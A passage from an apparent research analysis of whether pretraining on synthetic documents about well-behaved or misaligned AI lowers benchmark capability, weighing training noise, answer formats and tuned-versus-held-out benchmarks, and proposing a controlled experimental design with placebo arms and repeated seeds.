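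The two experiments give conflicting results on whether adding text from the start reduces capability more than adding it late. In Minder and colleagues' larger models, adding it from the start caused no reported capability loss, and adding it late caused a small one. In Tice and colleagues' models trained on unfiltered data, the end-to-end variant lost more than the late ones. That variant had ten times as much synthetic text, which may have been too much. It also read its ordinary documents in a new order, whereas Minder and colleagues kept the order fixed for the models given the text from the start. Because the larger loss occurred in the experiment with less control over chance, training noise is a serious alternative explanation to all four mechanisms.

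## Do the score differences exceed training noise?

The first disagreement is over whether the aligned models lost any capability. If a repeat of the baseline run might have scored as low as they did, the loss could well be negligible. The other two views both depend on at least some of the drops being larger than chance would produce.

Chance can affect a comparison between two models in three ways. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, and a different set of the same difficulty would give slightly different scores. The wording of the prompt and the required answer format may suit one model better than another. Finally, two training runs with the same recipe produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the documents are random. This last source is training noise, which error bars on benchmark scores usually leave out.

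### The number of questions

Suppose two models answer shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of *N* questions correctly. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical error from the choice of questions, is about

√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *N*].

The standard ARC Easy test has 2,376 questions. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,838 for PIQA, 1,319 for GSM8K and 14,042 for MMLU. On ARC Easy, the unfiltered baseline scored 0.85 and the end-to-end aligned model 0.74, so the standard error of the difference is √[(0.1275 + 0.1924) / 2,376], or 1.16 points. The table gives the same calculation for five drops from the unfiltered baseline, assuming that Tice and colleagues ran the complete tests.

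| Model and benchmark | Drop (points) | Standard error (points) | Drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned end-to-end, ARC Easy | 11 | 1.16 | 9.5 |
| Aligned end-to-end, PIQA | 11 | 1.60 | 6.9 |
| Aligned end-to-end, GSM8K | 5 | 1.82 | 2.7 |
| Aligned end-to-end, MMLU | 2 | 0.60 | 3.4 |
| Aligned in continued pretraining, MMLU | 6 | 0.60 | 10.1 |

The choice of questions produces a difference of more than two standard errors about one time in twenty, and one of seven or more practically never, so it doesn't explain the large drops on ARC Easy, PIQA and MMLU. The GSM8K drop is less certain, because a difference that large comes up by chance about once in 150 comparisons, and ten models on seven benchmarks make 70 comparisons with the baseline. The 2-point MMLU drop is also uncertain, because scores are rounded to two decimals and the unrounded drop could be anything from one point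 to three.

A longer test would shrink these standard errors but would not make two training runs any more alike. If a developer trained the baseline recipe twice and gave both models the same 2,376 questions, the scores would still differ, and the formula would not predict by how much. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that a team had been comparing fine-tuning recipes using one run of each, in effect assuming that a second run would give the same score. When the team varied only the random seed, the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the error from the choice of questions.

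### Prompts and answer formats

Evaluators make many small choices that can greatly change a score. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) lists the prompt layout, the worked examples, the method of adjusting probabilities and the task format.

Madaan and colleagues tested ten 7-billion-parameter models on MMLU in two forms: the usual one with lettered options, and a cloze form that compares the probabilities the model assigns to each full answer as a continuation of the question. The models averaged 25.9% with letters, barely above guessing, and 37.5% in the cloze form. Llama 3 70B, a much stronger model, scored higher with letters, at 78.7% against 60.6%. A 13-billion-parameter model improved abruptly on the lettered form after about 800 billion tokens of training. A model's MMLU score can therefore rise or fall by many points without much change in its knowledge.

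Tice and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, but one prompt may still happen to suit the baseline. For their misalignment questions, they averaged over eight versions of each prompt. Judging by the standard errors they report, scores from single versions had standard deviations of about 1 to 7 points for the post-trained models given a system prompt that asks for helpful, honest and harmless behavior. Half of those versions reverse the order of the options, which probably adds to the variation. The capability scores seem to come from one prompt per benchmark, so they could easily be a few points off.

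The PIQA scores look particularly dependent on the testing method. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered base model scored 76%. The unfiltered baseline in the later study started from the same pretraining checkpoint but scored 66% after its own midtraining and post-training. Llama 2 7B also scored only 65% in the later study, although Madaan and colleagues' ten models, with the same architecture and about a tenth as much training text, averaged 76.9%.

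A difference in answer format could account for much of this gap. *Global PIQA* (2025), a multilingual benchmark in the same style, scores base models on the probabilities they assign to the candidate solutions, but has instruction-following models write an answer that a program checks. Tice and colleagues chose a sampling temperature, which matters only when a model writes its answers, so their models probably had to write them. The baseline probably often assigns the right solution a higher probability but fails to select it in writing, since post-training seems unlikely to have erased so much knowledge of everyday objects. The 11-point drop in the end-to-end aligned model could come from the same failure, which would still inconvenience users but would not mean that the model had lost physical common sense.

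### Measurements of training noise

Researchers measure training noise by training the same model several times and changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters, the order of the data, or both. Repeated training is expensive, so the best evidence on full pretraining comes from shorter runs or from models smaller than Tice and colleagues'.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection of repeated training runs. It combines 45 newly trained models with five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. All 50 runs used the same 300 billion tokens, and each seed changed both the starting parameters and the way documents were grouped into batches. Accuracy was generally consistent among models of the same size. The researchers looked for outliers on four tasks where every model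 scored above chance, including ARC Easy and PIQA. Only two runs were more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models with sudden spikes in their loss, the prediction error that training is meant to reduce.

Even the runs that trained normally differed more than their total scores suggest, because similar totals came partly from getting different questions right. Models of the same size trained with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

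Tice and colleagues cite this work both when they concede that they lacked the resources to measure natural variation and when they describe training as "surprisingly stable" across seeds. The results support both statements, since most runs were stable but two of the ten at the largest size were not. With one run per variant, nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the end-to-end aligned model was an ordinary run or an outlier, though a spike in its training loss would strongly suggest an outlier.

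Madaan and colleagues' ten models are the closest match in size, each with 7 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens. They differed only in their starting parameters and read the data in the same order. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting parameters and another ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot with one of these changes usually varied a lot with the other, and also between late checkpoints of a single run. They could therefore estimate noise from the last checkpoints of one run, without repeating it.

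They then compared this noise with the signal, which they defined as the largest gap between any two models in a group trained on 25 different corpora. The table shows the ratio for 1-billion-parameter models, next to the seed variation that Madaan and colleagues found.

| Benchmark | Mean score of ten 7B models (%) | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Signal-to-noise ratio at 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
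| ARC Easy | Not tested | Not tested | 21.0 |
| HellaSwag | 70.1 | 0.21 | 11.8 |
| MMLU, lettered | 25.9 | 0.57 | 9.8 |
| PIQA | 76.9 | 0.41 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K | 4.1 | 0.41 | 1.2 |

ARC Easy and HellaSwag are the most dependable of these benchmarks, and GSM8K is the least. Heineman and colleagues used 150-million-parameter models to predict which of two corpora would give the better 1-billion-parameter model. Their predictions were right in 93% of cases using ARC Easy, 73% using PIQA and 46% using GSM8K, which is slightly worse than chance. GSM8K did poorly partly because such small models can hardly solve its problems. Measuring the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, instead of counting right answers, raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 4.2 to 8.8 on PIQA.

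By these measurements, ordinary training noise is far too small to explain the large drops. If single PIQA scores have a standard deviation of 0.41 points, the difference between two runs has one of about 0.6, and a drop of 11 points is nearly 20 times that. PIQA's low ratio makes the drop even more surprising. Across 25 corpora, the best and worst PIQA scores were only about four standard deviations of noise apart, so even a complete change of training text had a limited effect. ARC Easy's drop is also hard to attribute to noise, because its scores are so stable. The evidence on GSM8K is much weaker, because variation around a score of 4% is a poor guide to variation in models that score 35%.

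Results from 2026 mostly agree with those of Heineman and colleagues, who used somewhat smaller models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports benchmark averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. Adding a short stage of artificial text before pretraining raised the average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so a real effect of two points was easy to see. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the baseline varied by 1.6 points and the intervention's effect changed sign between seeds.

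*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) trained some models on randomly selected text from DCLM, which Tice and colleagues also used. Across three seeds, these models' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 points at 1.3 billion parameters and 0.03 at 3.3 billion, although three runs are too few to estimate such a small value precisely. With text from another web collection, changing which documents were randomly selected moved the averages by a similar amount. This matters for the filtered models because their replacement documents were also selected at random.

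Even if the standard deviation for each run were 0.56 points, the end-to-end aligned model's average drop of 4.6 points would be about six times the typical difference between two runs. The late variants' drops of around 2 points would be about two and a half times that difference, which suggests a real drop but doesn't establish one.

Two other results suggest that this may understate the noise. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy "varies greatly" across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even with the same data order, though HellaSwag was relatively stable there too. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) found that the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variation in results after fine-tuning, so a difference between two pretraining runs can still matter a great deal after identical further training. When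 the researchers recombined the starting parameters and data orders of ten seeds, neither the parameters nor the data order from a good run reliably produced good results in a new pairing. Tice and colleagues scored their models only after post-training, where such seed effects could add to the noise in the base models.

### The same documents on another corpus

Tice and colleagues never repeated a run, but two of their experiments were nearly repeats. They added the same kind and amount of aligned text end-to-end to both the unfiltered and the filtered corpus, with the same training settings. The filter alone had little effect on ARC Easy or PIQA, so if the aligned documents damage particular skills, they should do roughly the same damage on both corpora. The table gives the change from the baseline trained on the same corpus.

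| Benchmark | Unfiltered corpus (points) | Filtered corpus (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | −11 | +1 |
| PIQA | −11 | +1 |
| GSM8K | −5 | −11 |
| MMLU | −2 | 0 |
| IFEval | 0 | −2 |
| PopQA | −1 | +1 |
| CUTE | −2 | +2 |
| Average | −4.6 | −1.1 |

On the filtered corpus, the two largest losses, in science and physical common sense, disappear, but the score on GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark, falls from 0.35 to 0.24. That drop is about six standard errors, so the choice of questions can't explain it either. Because the losses shift from one set of skills to another between two such similar experiments, they look more like instability than damage to any particular skill.

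The mismatch also gives a rough estimate of how much scores would have to vary between training runs if the documents had the same true effect on both corpora. The 12-point gap between −11 and +1 would then come from chance in four models, two aligned and two baselines. If each model's score has a standard deviation of *σ*, the gap has a standard deviation of 2*σ*. Treating 12 points as one standard deviation puts *σ* at around 6 points for both ARC Easy and PIQA. The difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, so a drop of 11 would be unremarkable.

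A standard deviation estimated from one gap is unreliable, but 6 points is about fifteen times the standard deviation Madaan and colleagues measured on PIQA. Ordinary variation between seeds is therefore not a satisfying explanation on its own. Something else must have made these scores unstable, such as a bad run or a fragile answer format. A bad run is quite plausible for ARC Easy, where the end-to-end aligned model scored 0.74 and the other ten models scored between 0.79 and 0.85.

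### The pattern in the PIQA scores

PIQA scores across the eleven models range from 0.54, close to chance, to 0.69, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Several models score low, so a single bad run does not explain the spread. The highest score belongs to a model trained on the filtered corpus with aligned text added in midtraining.

On the unfiltered corpus, models trained with aligned documents score within a point of those trained with misaligned documents, for each of the three ways of adding the documents. This is the best argument that the score differences are not all noise. If chance moved each score independently by 5 points, all three pairs would match this closely in fewer than one experiment in a hundred. The match is less surprising than that because the four late models share a pretraining checkpoint, but the two end-to-end models were pretrained separately and still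 scored only a point apart.

The synthetic text, or the way the researchers added it, therefore probably lowered PIQA scores for models trained on the unfiltered corpus. This can't be a general effect of such text, because the aligned models trained on the filtered corpus did about as well as their baseline.

A change in how the models answer would fit these results better than a loss of knowledge, but a bias toward the first option is probably not the cause. A model that always picked the first option would score about 50% on PIQA whatever it knew. On the misalignment questions, however, Tice and colleagues found that the unfiltered baseline had the strongest first-option bias of all their models. If the models behaved similarly on PIQA, the bias should have hurt the baseline more than the models that scored below it. Other failures remain possible, such as replying in a form that the scoring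 program doesn't recognize.

### One baseline for ten comparisons

One argument for a real loss of capability is that all ten other models have lower average scores than the unfiltered baseline. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, all ten would score below the baseline in about one in a thousand experiments.

All ten comparisons use the same baseline run, so they are not independent. If that run scored high by chance, all ten models look worse than they are. If no intervention had any effect and the eleven averages differed only by chance, each model would be equally likely to come first, and the baseline would beat the other ten one time in eleven. The figure would be closer to one in 25 if most of the chance variation arose in pretraining, because the baseline's checkpoint would have to be the best of five and the baseline would have to be the best of the five models that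 start from it. The ten lower scores are still some evidence of a cost, but far weaker evidence than ten independent results would be.

The size of the gap is also inconclusive. The other ten models average 47.3% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the baseline's 49.3% is 1.7 standard deviations above their mean. If the baseline scored 2 points high by chance, that would explain the whole average loss. The filtered baseline is a partial check because it comes from a different pretraining run. The three aligned models on the filtered corpus show little sign of a consistent loss against it. A second unfiltered baseline with a new seed would be a better check, and it would improve every comparison on the unfiltered corpus.

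A lucky baseline can't explain the MMLU scores, however. Nine of the eleven models score between 0.51 and 0.53, so the baseline's 0.53 is not unusual. The exceptions are the two late aligned variants on unfiltered data, which both score 0.47. That is about 5 points below the mean of the other nine, or six times their standard deviation. Choosing the two lowest scores after seeing the results exaggerates how unusual they are, and the two models share a pretraining checkpoint and synthetic documents, so their scores aren't independent. Even so, this drop is harder to attribute to chance than the larger ones on ARC Easy and PIQA, because the other nine models' MMLU scores vary so little.

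Late aligned text left MMLU within a point of the baseline on the filtered corpus, which weakens the case. The drop could also come from the test format. Tice and colleagues ran MMLU without worked examples, so a model that had become slightly worse at choosing a letter would have had none to guide it. On ARC Easy, where the prompt included 25 examples, the same two models lost only 2 points. Scoring their MMLU answers in cloze form would help show whether they had lost knowledge or only some skill at multiple choice.

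## Do the losses fall mainly on the tuned benchmarks?

If the losses come from disturbing a tuned data mix, they should fall mainly on the benchmarks that guided the choice of text, because nobody selected the text to suit the others. The published scores allow a rough test of this, because Tice and colleagues mark MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA as benchmarks that DCLM was optimised for, which leaves IFEval, PopQA and CUTE as held out.

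Relative to the unfiltered baseline, the end-to-end aligned model's four tuned scores changed by −2, −11, −5 and −11 points, an average of −7.25. Its three held-out scores changed by 0, −1 and −2, an average of −1. The table shows the same comparison with the unfiltered baseline for the other models on the unfiltered corpus and for the filtered baseline.

| Model | Four tuned benchmarks (points) | Three held-out benchmarks (points) |
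|---|---|---|
| Aligned, end-to-end | −7.3 | −1.0 |
| Aligned, midtraining | −3.5 | −0.3 |
| Aligned, continued pretraining | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Misaligned, end-to-end | −4.3 | −2.0 |
| Misaligned, midtraining | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| Misaligned, continued pretraining | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Filtered baseline | −0.8 | −2.3 |

Five of the six models trained with synthetic text lost more on the tuned benchmarks than on the others, as the explanation predicts. Filtering lowered scores more on the other benchmarks, although it changed the pretraining mix far more than the synthetic documents did.

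The source table rounds scores to two decimals, so each change in score could be off by as much as a point. These errors mostly cancel in the averages, where the typical error is about 0.2 points. Rounding can't explain the contrast for the end-to-end aligned model, and it is unlikely to explain the reversal for filtering. It could easily explain the small reversal for misaligned text in continued pretraining.

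The filtering result depends on one benchmark, CUTE, which fell by 5 points while IFEval and PopQA each fell by 1. Without CUTE, the held-out loss is 1.0 points and the tuned loss 0.8, so the losses from filtering don't fall mainly on either set. This still counts slightly against the tuned-mix explanation, which predicts a larger loss on the tuned benchmarks.

The same low CUTE score complicates the comparisons on the filtered corpus. Relative to the filtered baseline, adding aligned text lowers the tuned average by 0.5 to 2.3 points and raises the held-out average by 0.3 to 2.0. Much of the held-out gain is CUTE recovering from 0.28, so these averages are weaker evidence than they appear that the losses fall mainly on the tuned benchmarks. In the end-to-end model, the drop in the tuned average comes entirely from an 11-point fall on GSM8K, the least tuned of the four.

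If tuning caused the losses, the most heavily tuned benchmarks should fall the most. This holds for the end-to-end aligned model, which lost the most on ARC Easy and PIQA. Both were targets of the ClimbMix search and were among the tests used to develop DCLM. The late aligned variants fit less well. They lost only 2 points on ARC Easy but 6 on MMLU, which the ClimbMix search did not target.

### Less room to fall

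The unfiltered baseline already scores low on two of the held-out benchmarks, PopQA and CUTE, so those scores have little room to fall. It averages 35 points above guessing on the four tuned benchmarks, but its PopQA score can drop by at most 11 points.

The guessing level for CUTE is harder to work out because the benchmark mixes several kinds of question. *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) puts it at 50% for tasks that ask whether a word or sentence contains something, or which of two words is more similar to a third, and at 0% for the rest, such as spelling a word or swapping letters. *StochasTok* (2025) counts 14 question types in the benchmark, four of which have two possible answers. If all 14 have equal weight, guessing scores 4 × 50% / 14, or about 14%, so the baseline's score of 33% can fall by about 19 points before it reaches the guessing level.

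Models of this kind normally score low on CUTE because they process text in chunks of several letters rather than as separate letters. Edman and colleagues found that models could usually spell a word out but often failed when they had to change its letters. CUTE can still register a loss, since scores fell by 7 points in the end-to-end misaligned model and by 5 in the filtered baseline.

PopQA is much less informative. OLMo 3 7B scores 51 points higher than the unfiltered baseline on GSM8K, but both score 0.11 on PopQA. If such a large difference in general ability doesn't show up on PopQA, a slight loss probably won't either.

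PopQA and CUTE had limited room to fall, which explains part of the contrast in points. In the end-to-end aligned model, the tuned benchmarks lost an average of 27% of their scores above guessing. The same percentage loss would have lowered PopQA and CUTE by only 3 and 5 points. They fell by 1 and 2 points, so limited room does not explain all of the contrast.

### What post-training does to IFEval

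IFEval scores are high enough for a loss to show, but they depend largely on post-training, which was the same for every model. The models were trained on about 137,000 conversations on following precise instructions, and then on about 42,000 pairs of better and worse answers. This training seems to have had a large effect, since the unfiltered baseline beats Llama 2 7B by 17 points on IFEval but by only 1 point on PIQA.

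However, models given the same post-training can still score differently. The post-training data contained about 270,000 mathematics conversations, yet the eleven models' GSM8K scores range from 0.24 to 0.38. Their IFEval scores range only from 0.59 to 0.65. Differences caused by pretraining can evidently persist after direct training on some skills, so the similar IFEval scores could also mean that the synthetic text did not harm instruction following.

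Excluding IFEval, the end-to-end aligned model loses 1.5 points on the held-out benchmarks, still far less than the 7.3 it loses on the tuned ones. The end-to-end misaligned model loses about as much on both sets, with an average drop of 4.5 points on the other two held-out benchmarks and 4.3 on the four tuned ones. Its 3-point gain on IFEval had hidden the held-out losses.

### Leaving out PIQA and subtracting the guessing level

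PIQA accounts for much of the loss on the tuned benchmarks, and its scores seem to depend on how the evaluators ask for an answer. Removing it shows how much the pattern depends on one doubtful benchmark.

A separate correction is to measure each loss as a share of the baseline's score above guessing. If *b* is the baseline's score, *s* the other model's score and *c* the score from guessing, the share lost is

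(*b* − *s*) / (*b* − *c*).

Researchers already make similar corrections to CUTE scores. *StochasTok* rescales accuracy so that guessing scores zero, and *Byte Language Models* (2026) converts a score of *a* on the yes-or-no containment tasks to 2*a* − 1, with a minimum of zero. Both papers correct individual tasks, but Tice and colleagues published only an overall CUTE score, so the calculation below subtracts the average guessing level of 14%. It also treats the guessing level on IFEval as zero, which slightly understates any change there.

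| Model | Tuned without PIQA (points) | Held-out (points) | Tuned (share) | Tuned without PIQA (share) | Held-out (share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, end-to-end | −6.0 | −1.0 | −27% | −13% | −7% |
| Aligned, midtraining | −2.0 | −0.3 | −17% | −6% | −2% |
| Aligned, continued pretraining | −2.3 | −1.0 | −10% | −7% | −5% |
| Misaligned, end-to-end | −1.7 | −2.0 | −21% | −3% | −17% |
| Misaligned, midtraining | 0.0 | −0.7 | −12% | 0% | −5% |
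| Misaligned, continued pretraining | +0.7 | −0.7 | −3% | +2% | −5% |
| Filtered baseline | −0.7 | −2.3 | −2% | −1% | −12% |

Subtracting the guessing level is not enough to remove the pattern, since five of the six models with synthetic text still lost a larger share on the tuned benchmarks. But the subtraction gives PIQA even more weight. The baseline scores only 16 points above guessing on PIQA, so each point lost is about 6% of that margin.

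Leaving out PIQA changes the result much more. The three aligned models still lost more on the tuned benchmarks, but the three misaligned ones lost more on the held-out benchmarks, whether the losses are measured in points or shares. The tuned-mix explanation doesn't easily account for this difference, because both sets of documents disturbed the mix about equally.

Even for the aligned models, much of the remaining difference in the share of the score lost comes from IFEval. In the end-to-end model, scores above guessing fell by an average of 10% on PopQA and CUTE, close to the 13% on the tuned benchmarks without PIQA. In the continued-pretraining variant, both figures are 7%. Only the midtraining variant has a clear relative gap, with a 3% loss on PopQA and CUTE and 6% on the tuned benchmarks, and that gap depends on the drop in MMLU.

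These percentages are rough because a published drop of one point could be anything from zero to two before rounding, and one point on PopQA is 9% of the baseline's score. But leaving PopQA out doesn't change which group lost the larger share in any row of the table without PIQA.

A fair objection to removing PIQA is that its score fell further than most of the others, and discarding a large loss after seeing the results will always make the tuned group look better. The recalculation can't prove that the tuned benchmarks are no more vulnerable than the others, but it shows that the evidence for greater vulnerability depends heavily on PIQA, and entirely on PIQA for the misaligned models.

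### Practice at multiple choice

The tuned benchmarks were used to select the data, but they also differ from the held-out benchmarks in format. MMLU, ARC Easy and PIQA are multiple-choice tests, while IFEval, PopQA and most CUTE tasks require the model to write an answer. A model that became worse at choosing between options would therefore lose mainly on the tuned benchmarks, even if nobody had used them to select the data.

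A model's skill with a test's format can add many points to its benchmark score. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied what happens when developers use their knowledge of the tests to choose training data, which they call training on the test task. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer text during pretraining, or choose a data mix by its benchmark scores. Neither requires training on the actual test questions, which would be cheating.

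The researchers compared 56 base models ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, using about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for multiple choice and about 600,000 worked problems for arithmetic. When they tested the fine-tuned models, they found no significant difference between the older and newer ones.

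To check that training on the task could produce such a gap, they fine-tuned only some of the older models on the task data. Those models gained an advantage similar to that of the newer models, and the advantage disappeared when they fine-tuned both groups further.

Their results on question format are the most relevant to the scores discussed here. Newer models had no significant advantage on HellaSwag or ARC Challenge, a harder relative of ARC Easy, when the researchers scored each answer separately. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, the newer models did better than older ones. On MMLU, they replaced the lettered options with separate scoring, and the newer models' advantage disappeared. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues concluded that the newer models did better on MMLU largely because they were better at multiple choice, not because they knew more.

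Tice and colleagues cite this work as a reason for giving all eleven of their models a billion tokens of multiple-choice practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used far less to equalize their models, about 30 million tokens repeated three times. The last round of Tice and colleagues' practice, in post-training, came after the synthetic documents. Unequal practice is therefore a poor explanation for the differences between the eleven models.

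The billion tokens of explicit practice at answering questions also weaken the tuned-mix explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that datasets like DCLM, whose classifier was trained partly on instructions and answers, may do well largely because they contain more text resembling the test tasks. If so, DCLM's advantage from tuning came partly from similar practice. The explicit practice should have made most of that benefit redundant, so diluting DCLM by 1% would have even less effect on these tests.

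Added documents could still change how a model chooses between options without changing how much practice it has had. O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar when they trained filtered models on synthetic documents containing false biology. They expected the models to do worse on hazardous biology questions, but the scores often went up. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test. One such shortcut, always picking the longest answer, scored 46% on the original version of the test, where guessing would score 25%.

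However, a general loss of skill at multiple choice does not explain the aligned models' results especially well. It should have lowered all three test scores together, but the end-to-end model lost 11 points on ARC Easy and PIQA and only 2 on MMLU, while the continued-pretraining variant lost 6 on MMLU and 2 on ARC Easy. The lack of worked examples in the MMLU prompt might explain some of this pattern. Separate scores for CUTE's two-option tasks would help test the multiple-choice explanation, because a model that had become worse at choosing between options should do worse on those tasks than on spelling.

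Of the seven benchmarks, only GSM8K could separate the effect of tuning from the effect of format, because Tice and colleagues count it as tuned and it is not multiple choice. GSM8K scores rose by 1 to 3 points in five of the six models with synthetic text on the unfiltered corpus, and fell only in the end-to-end aligned model. The results were therefore more like those of a held-out benchmark than a tuned one.

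That seems to favour format over tuning, but GSM8K hardly influenced the choice of DCLM's text. Moving GSM8K to the held-out group makes the contrast more consistent. All six models then lost more on the tuned tests, by between 1.3 and 8.0 points, while the largest loss on the other four was 2.0 points and two models gained slightly. But the tuned group then consists of exactly the three multiple-choice tests, so either format or tuning could explain the result, and no comparison among these seven benchmarks can separate the two.

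### How often chance would produce the split

Seven benchmarks can be split into a group of four and a group of three in 35 ways. If tuning had nothing to do with the losses, the real grouping would be no more likely than any other to show a large contrast. For the end-to-end aligned model, two of the 35 groupings show a contrast at least as large as the real one. These are the real grouping itself and the one that swaps MMLU and CUTE, which both fell by 2 points. The count is 7 for aligned text in midtraining, 10 for aligned text in continued pretraining, and 12 for misaligned text end-to-end.

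The result for the end-to-end aligned model is therefore suggestive, since chance would produce it about one time in 18. The other results are unremarkable. Even if the four tuned benchmarks had the four largest losses, with no ties, chance would produce that result one time in 35, so with this few benchmarks the test cannot give much stronger evidence from a single model.

The six models aren't six independent tests either, because they share a baseline and four of them share its pretraining checkpoint. The strongest contrast comes from a single run of the end-to-end aligned model, so we can't tell from the table whether its losses on ARC Easy and PIQA came from disturbing the data mix or from chance variation in that run.

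## How the capability cost of a data intervention should be measured

The aligned models differ from their baseline in several ways, so we can't tell from the published scores whether they lost capability because of the documents, the changed data mix or an unlucky run. A better experiment would change one thing at a time and train enough models to measure how much scores vary between runs of the same setup.

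### Three versions of the training text

Before training, the developer fixes the order of all the documents and reserves 1% of the places in it for the text under test. Ordinary documents fill those places in the baseline arm (an arm is a group of runs on the same version of the text), and documents about well-behaved AI fill them in the safety arm. Every model reads the other 99% in the same order, so reshuffling can't explain a difference between the arms, though it might explain differences between the end-to-end models that Tice and colleagues trained.

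Large developers already prepare data this way. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 501 billion parameters. The company compiled all its pretraining text into a fixed file in training order, and the training program did no sampling or shuffling of its own.

Filtering needs a different setup, because deleting a document shifts all the training data after it. Minder and colleagues avoided this by leaving the harmful documents in place and switching off learning from them. But their filtered model still read those documents as context, so a developer who plans to delete documents could replace each one with other text of the same length.

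A third arm trains on placebo documents, which match the safety documents except for their content about AI. The same language models would write them, in the same forms and lengths, with the same number of versions for each scenario. A scenario might have an office manager choose between two suppliers. The subject should be unrelated to what any of the benchmarks test, since placebo documents about household repairs, for example, could raise PIQA scores and make the safety documents look worse by comparison.

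Minder and colleagues ran something close to a placebo control in their smaller models. They replaced the first-person reflections with document summaries or third-person reflections, and models trained on either version scored about as low as the vanilla model on the constitution test. They used these variants to learn what made the reflections work, but the same design would separate the capability cost of the values from that of inserting synthetic text.

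The equivalent of a placebo for a filter is to remove the same amount of text on the same subjects, whether or not it discusses AI. If this lowers scores as much as the real filter does, the drop is caused by the missing technical prose rather than the missing AI discourse.

Suppose the baseline arm averages 50.0%, the placebo arm 48.5% and the safety arm 48.0%. Three quarters of the safety arm's loss would then come from the synthetic prose, and the developer should try more varied writing before giving up on the method.

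### Repeating the runs

Repeated seeds show whether a gap between arms is larger than the gap between two runs of the same recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* calls this the control condition and compares it to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. Each seed should set both the starting parameters and the order of the documents, and the developer should use each seed once in every arm. This keeps the order fixed within each comparison, and using several seeds keeps the result from depending on one lucky order.

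Researchers usually don't train with several seeds because it is expensive. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a suite of open models, estimated that training with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million, and the team trained one copy of each model instead.

A developer who can repeat only a few runs should repeat the baseline first, because every comparison uses it. With ten interventions and one baseline, the most efficient plan is to run the baseline about three times (√10) as often as each intervention. The developer should also decide in advance what to do with a run whose training loss spikes, as it did in the two outliers that van der Wal and colleagues found. Otherwise the developer may be tempted to discard a bad intervention run but keep a bad baseline run.

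### What to score

The main comparison should use held-out benchmarks. The tuned and held-out groups should each include both multiple-choice and written-answer tests, so the developer can separate the effect of tuning from the effect of format. The baseline must score well above guessing and well below the maximum on each benchmark.

It also helps to include tests that the intervention should not affect. When Reflection AI changed only its English web text, it used science and code as controls, expecting no change in either. In a safety experiment, the control could be a test of letter manipulation. If its scores move as much as those on the other tests, something is probably wrong with the comparison. A programming test belongs among the main benchmarks because the AI blocklist flagged so much text about software.

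Benchmarks sample only a small part of what a model knows, so the developer should also measure prediction loss on held-out text from several domains. Rathi and Radford used medical papers, biology papers, and a general set of physics, mathematics and philosophy papers. They used a language model to remove misplaced documents, then removed stray tokens. For an intervention on AI discourse, suitable domains would include machine-learning papers, software documentation, military news, fiction and practical instructions. A rise in loss only on machine-learning papers would suggest missing knowledge, whereas a small rise in every domain would suggest a general effect on training.

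Measures based on probability, like this one, also tend to vary less between runs than accuracy does. Madaan and colleagues found this on every benchmark where they tried both. On PIQA, the mean was 199 times the standard deviation for accuracy and 1,641 times for the probability measure. These ratios overstate the advantage, because a measure that hardly differs between good and bad models would also have a high ratio. Heineman and colleagues calculated signal-to-noise ratios, which avoid this problem and also favour probability measures on PIQA.

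Loss is an imperfect measure of capability too. A model that has drifted towards the style of synthetic prose may predict web text slightly worse without knowing any less. Rathi and Radford also warn that loss gives their masking method an unfair advantage, because masking directly stops the model from learning to predict the unwanted tokens, so they also tested their largest models with questions.

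The developer should run the benchmarks before and after post-training, with the base models scored on the probabilities they assign to each answer. The two results help to locate the problem:

| Base model | After post-training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | The model learned less, and post-training did not repair it |
| Lower | Same | Post-training repaired the loss |
| Same | Lower | The model has the knowledge but responds differently to post-training or to the answer format |

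Tice and colleagues could add the missing half of this table without new training, since they have published their models and many checkpoints. If the end-to-end aligned base model scores as well as the baseline on PIQA, its 11-point drop is not a loss of physical common sense.

### Re-tuning both mixes

None of these steps settles whether a loss comes from disturbing a tuned mix. Even with perfect controls and a hundred seeds, the safety arm would be using source shares that someone chose for a corpus without safety text. The decisive comparison gives each arm the mix that suits it best:

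1. Fix the amount of safety text and its place in training.
2. Search for the best shares of the ordinary sources in both arms, with the same method, the same number of trial models and the same tuning benchmarks.
3. Train the winning mix from each arm at full size, with new seeds.
4. Compare the two on benchmarks that neither search used.

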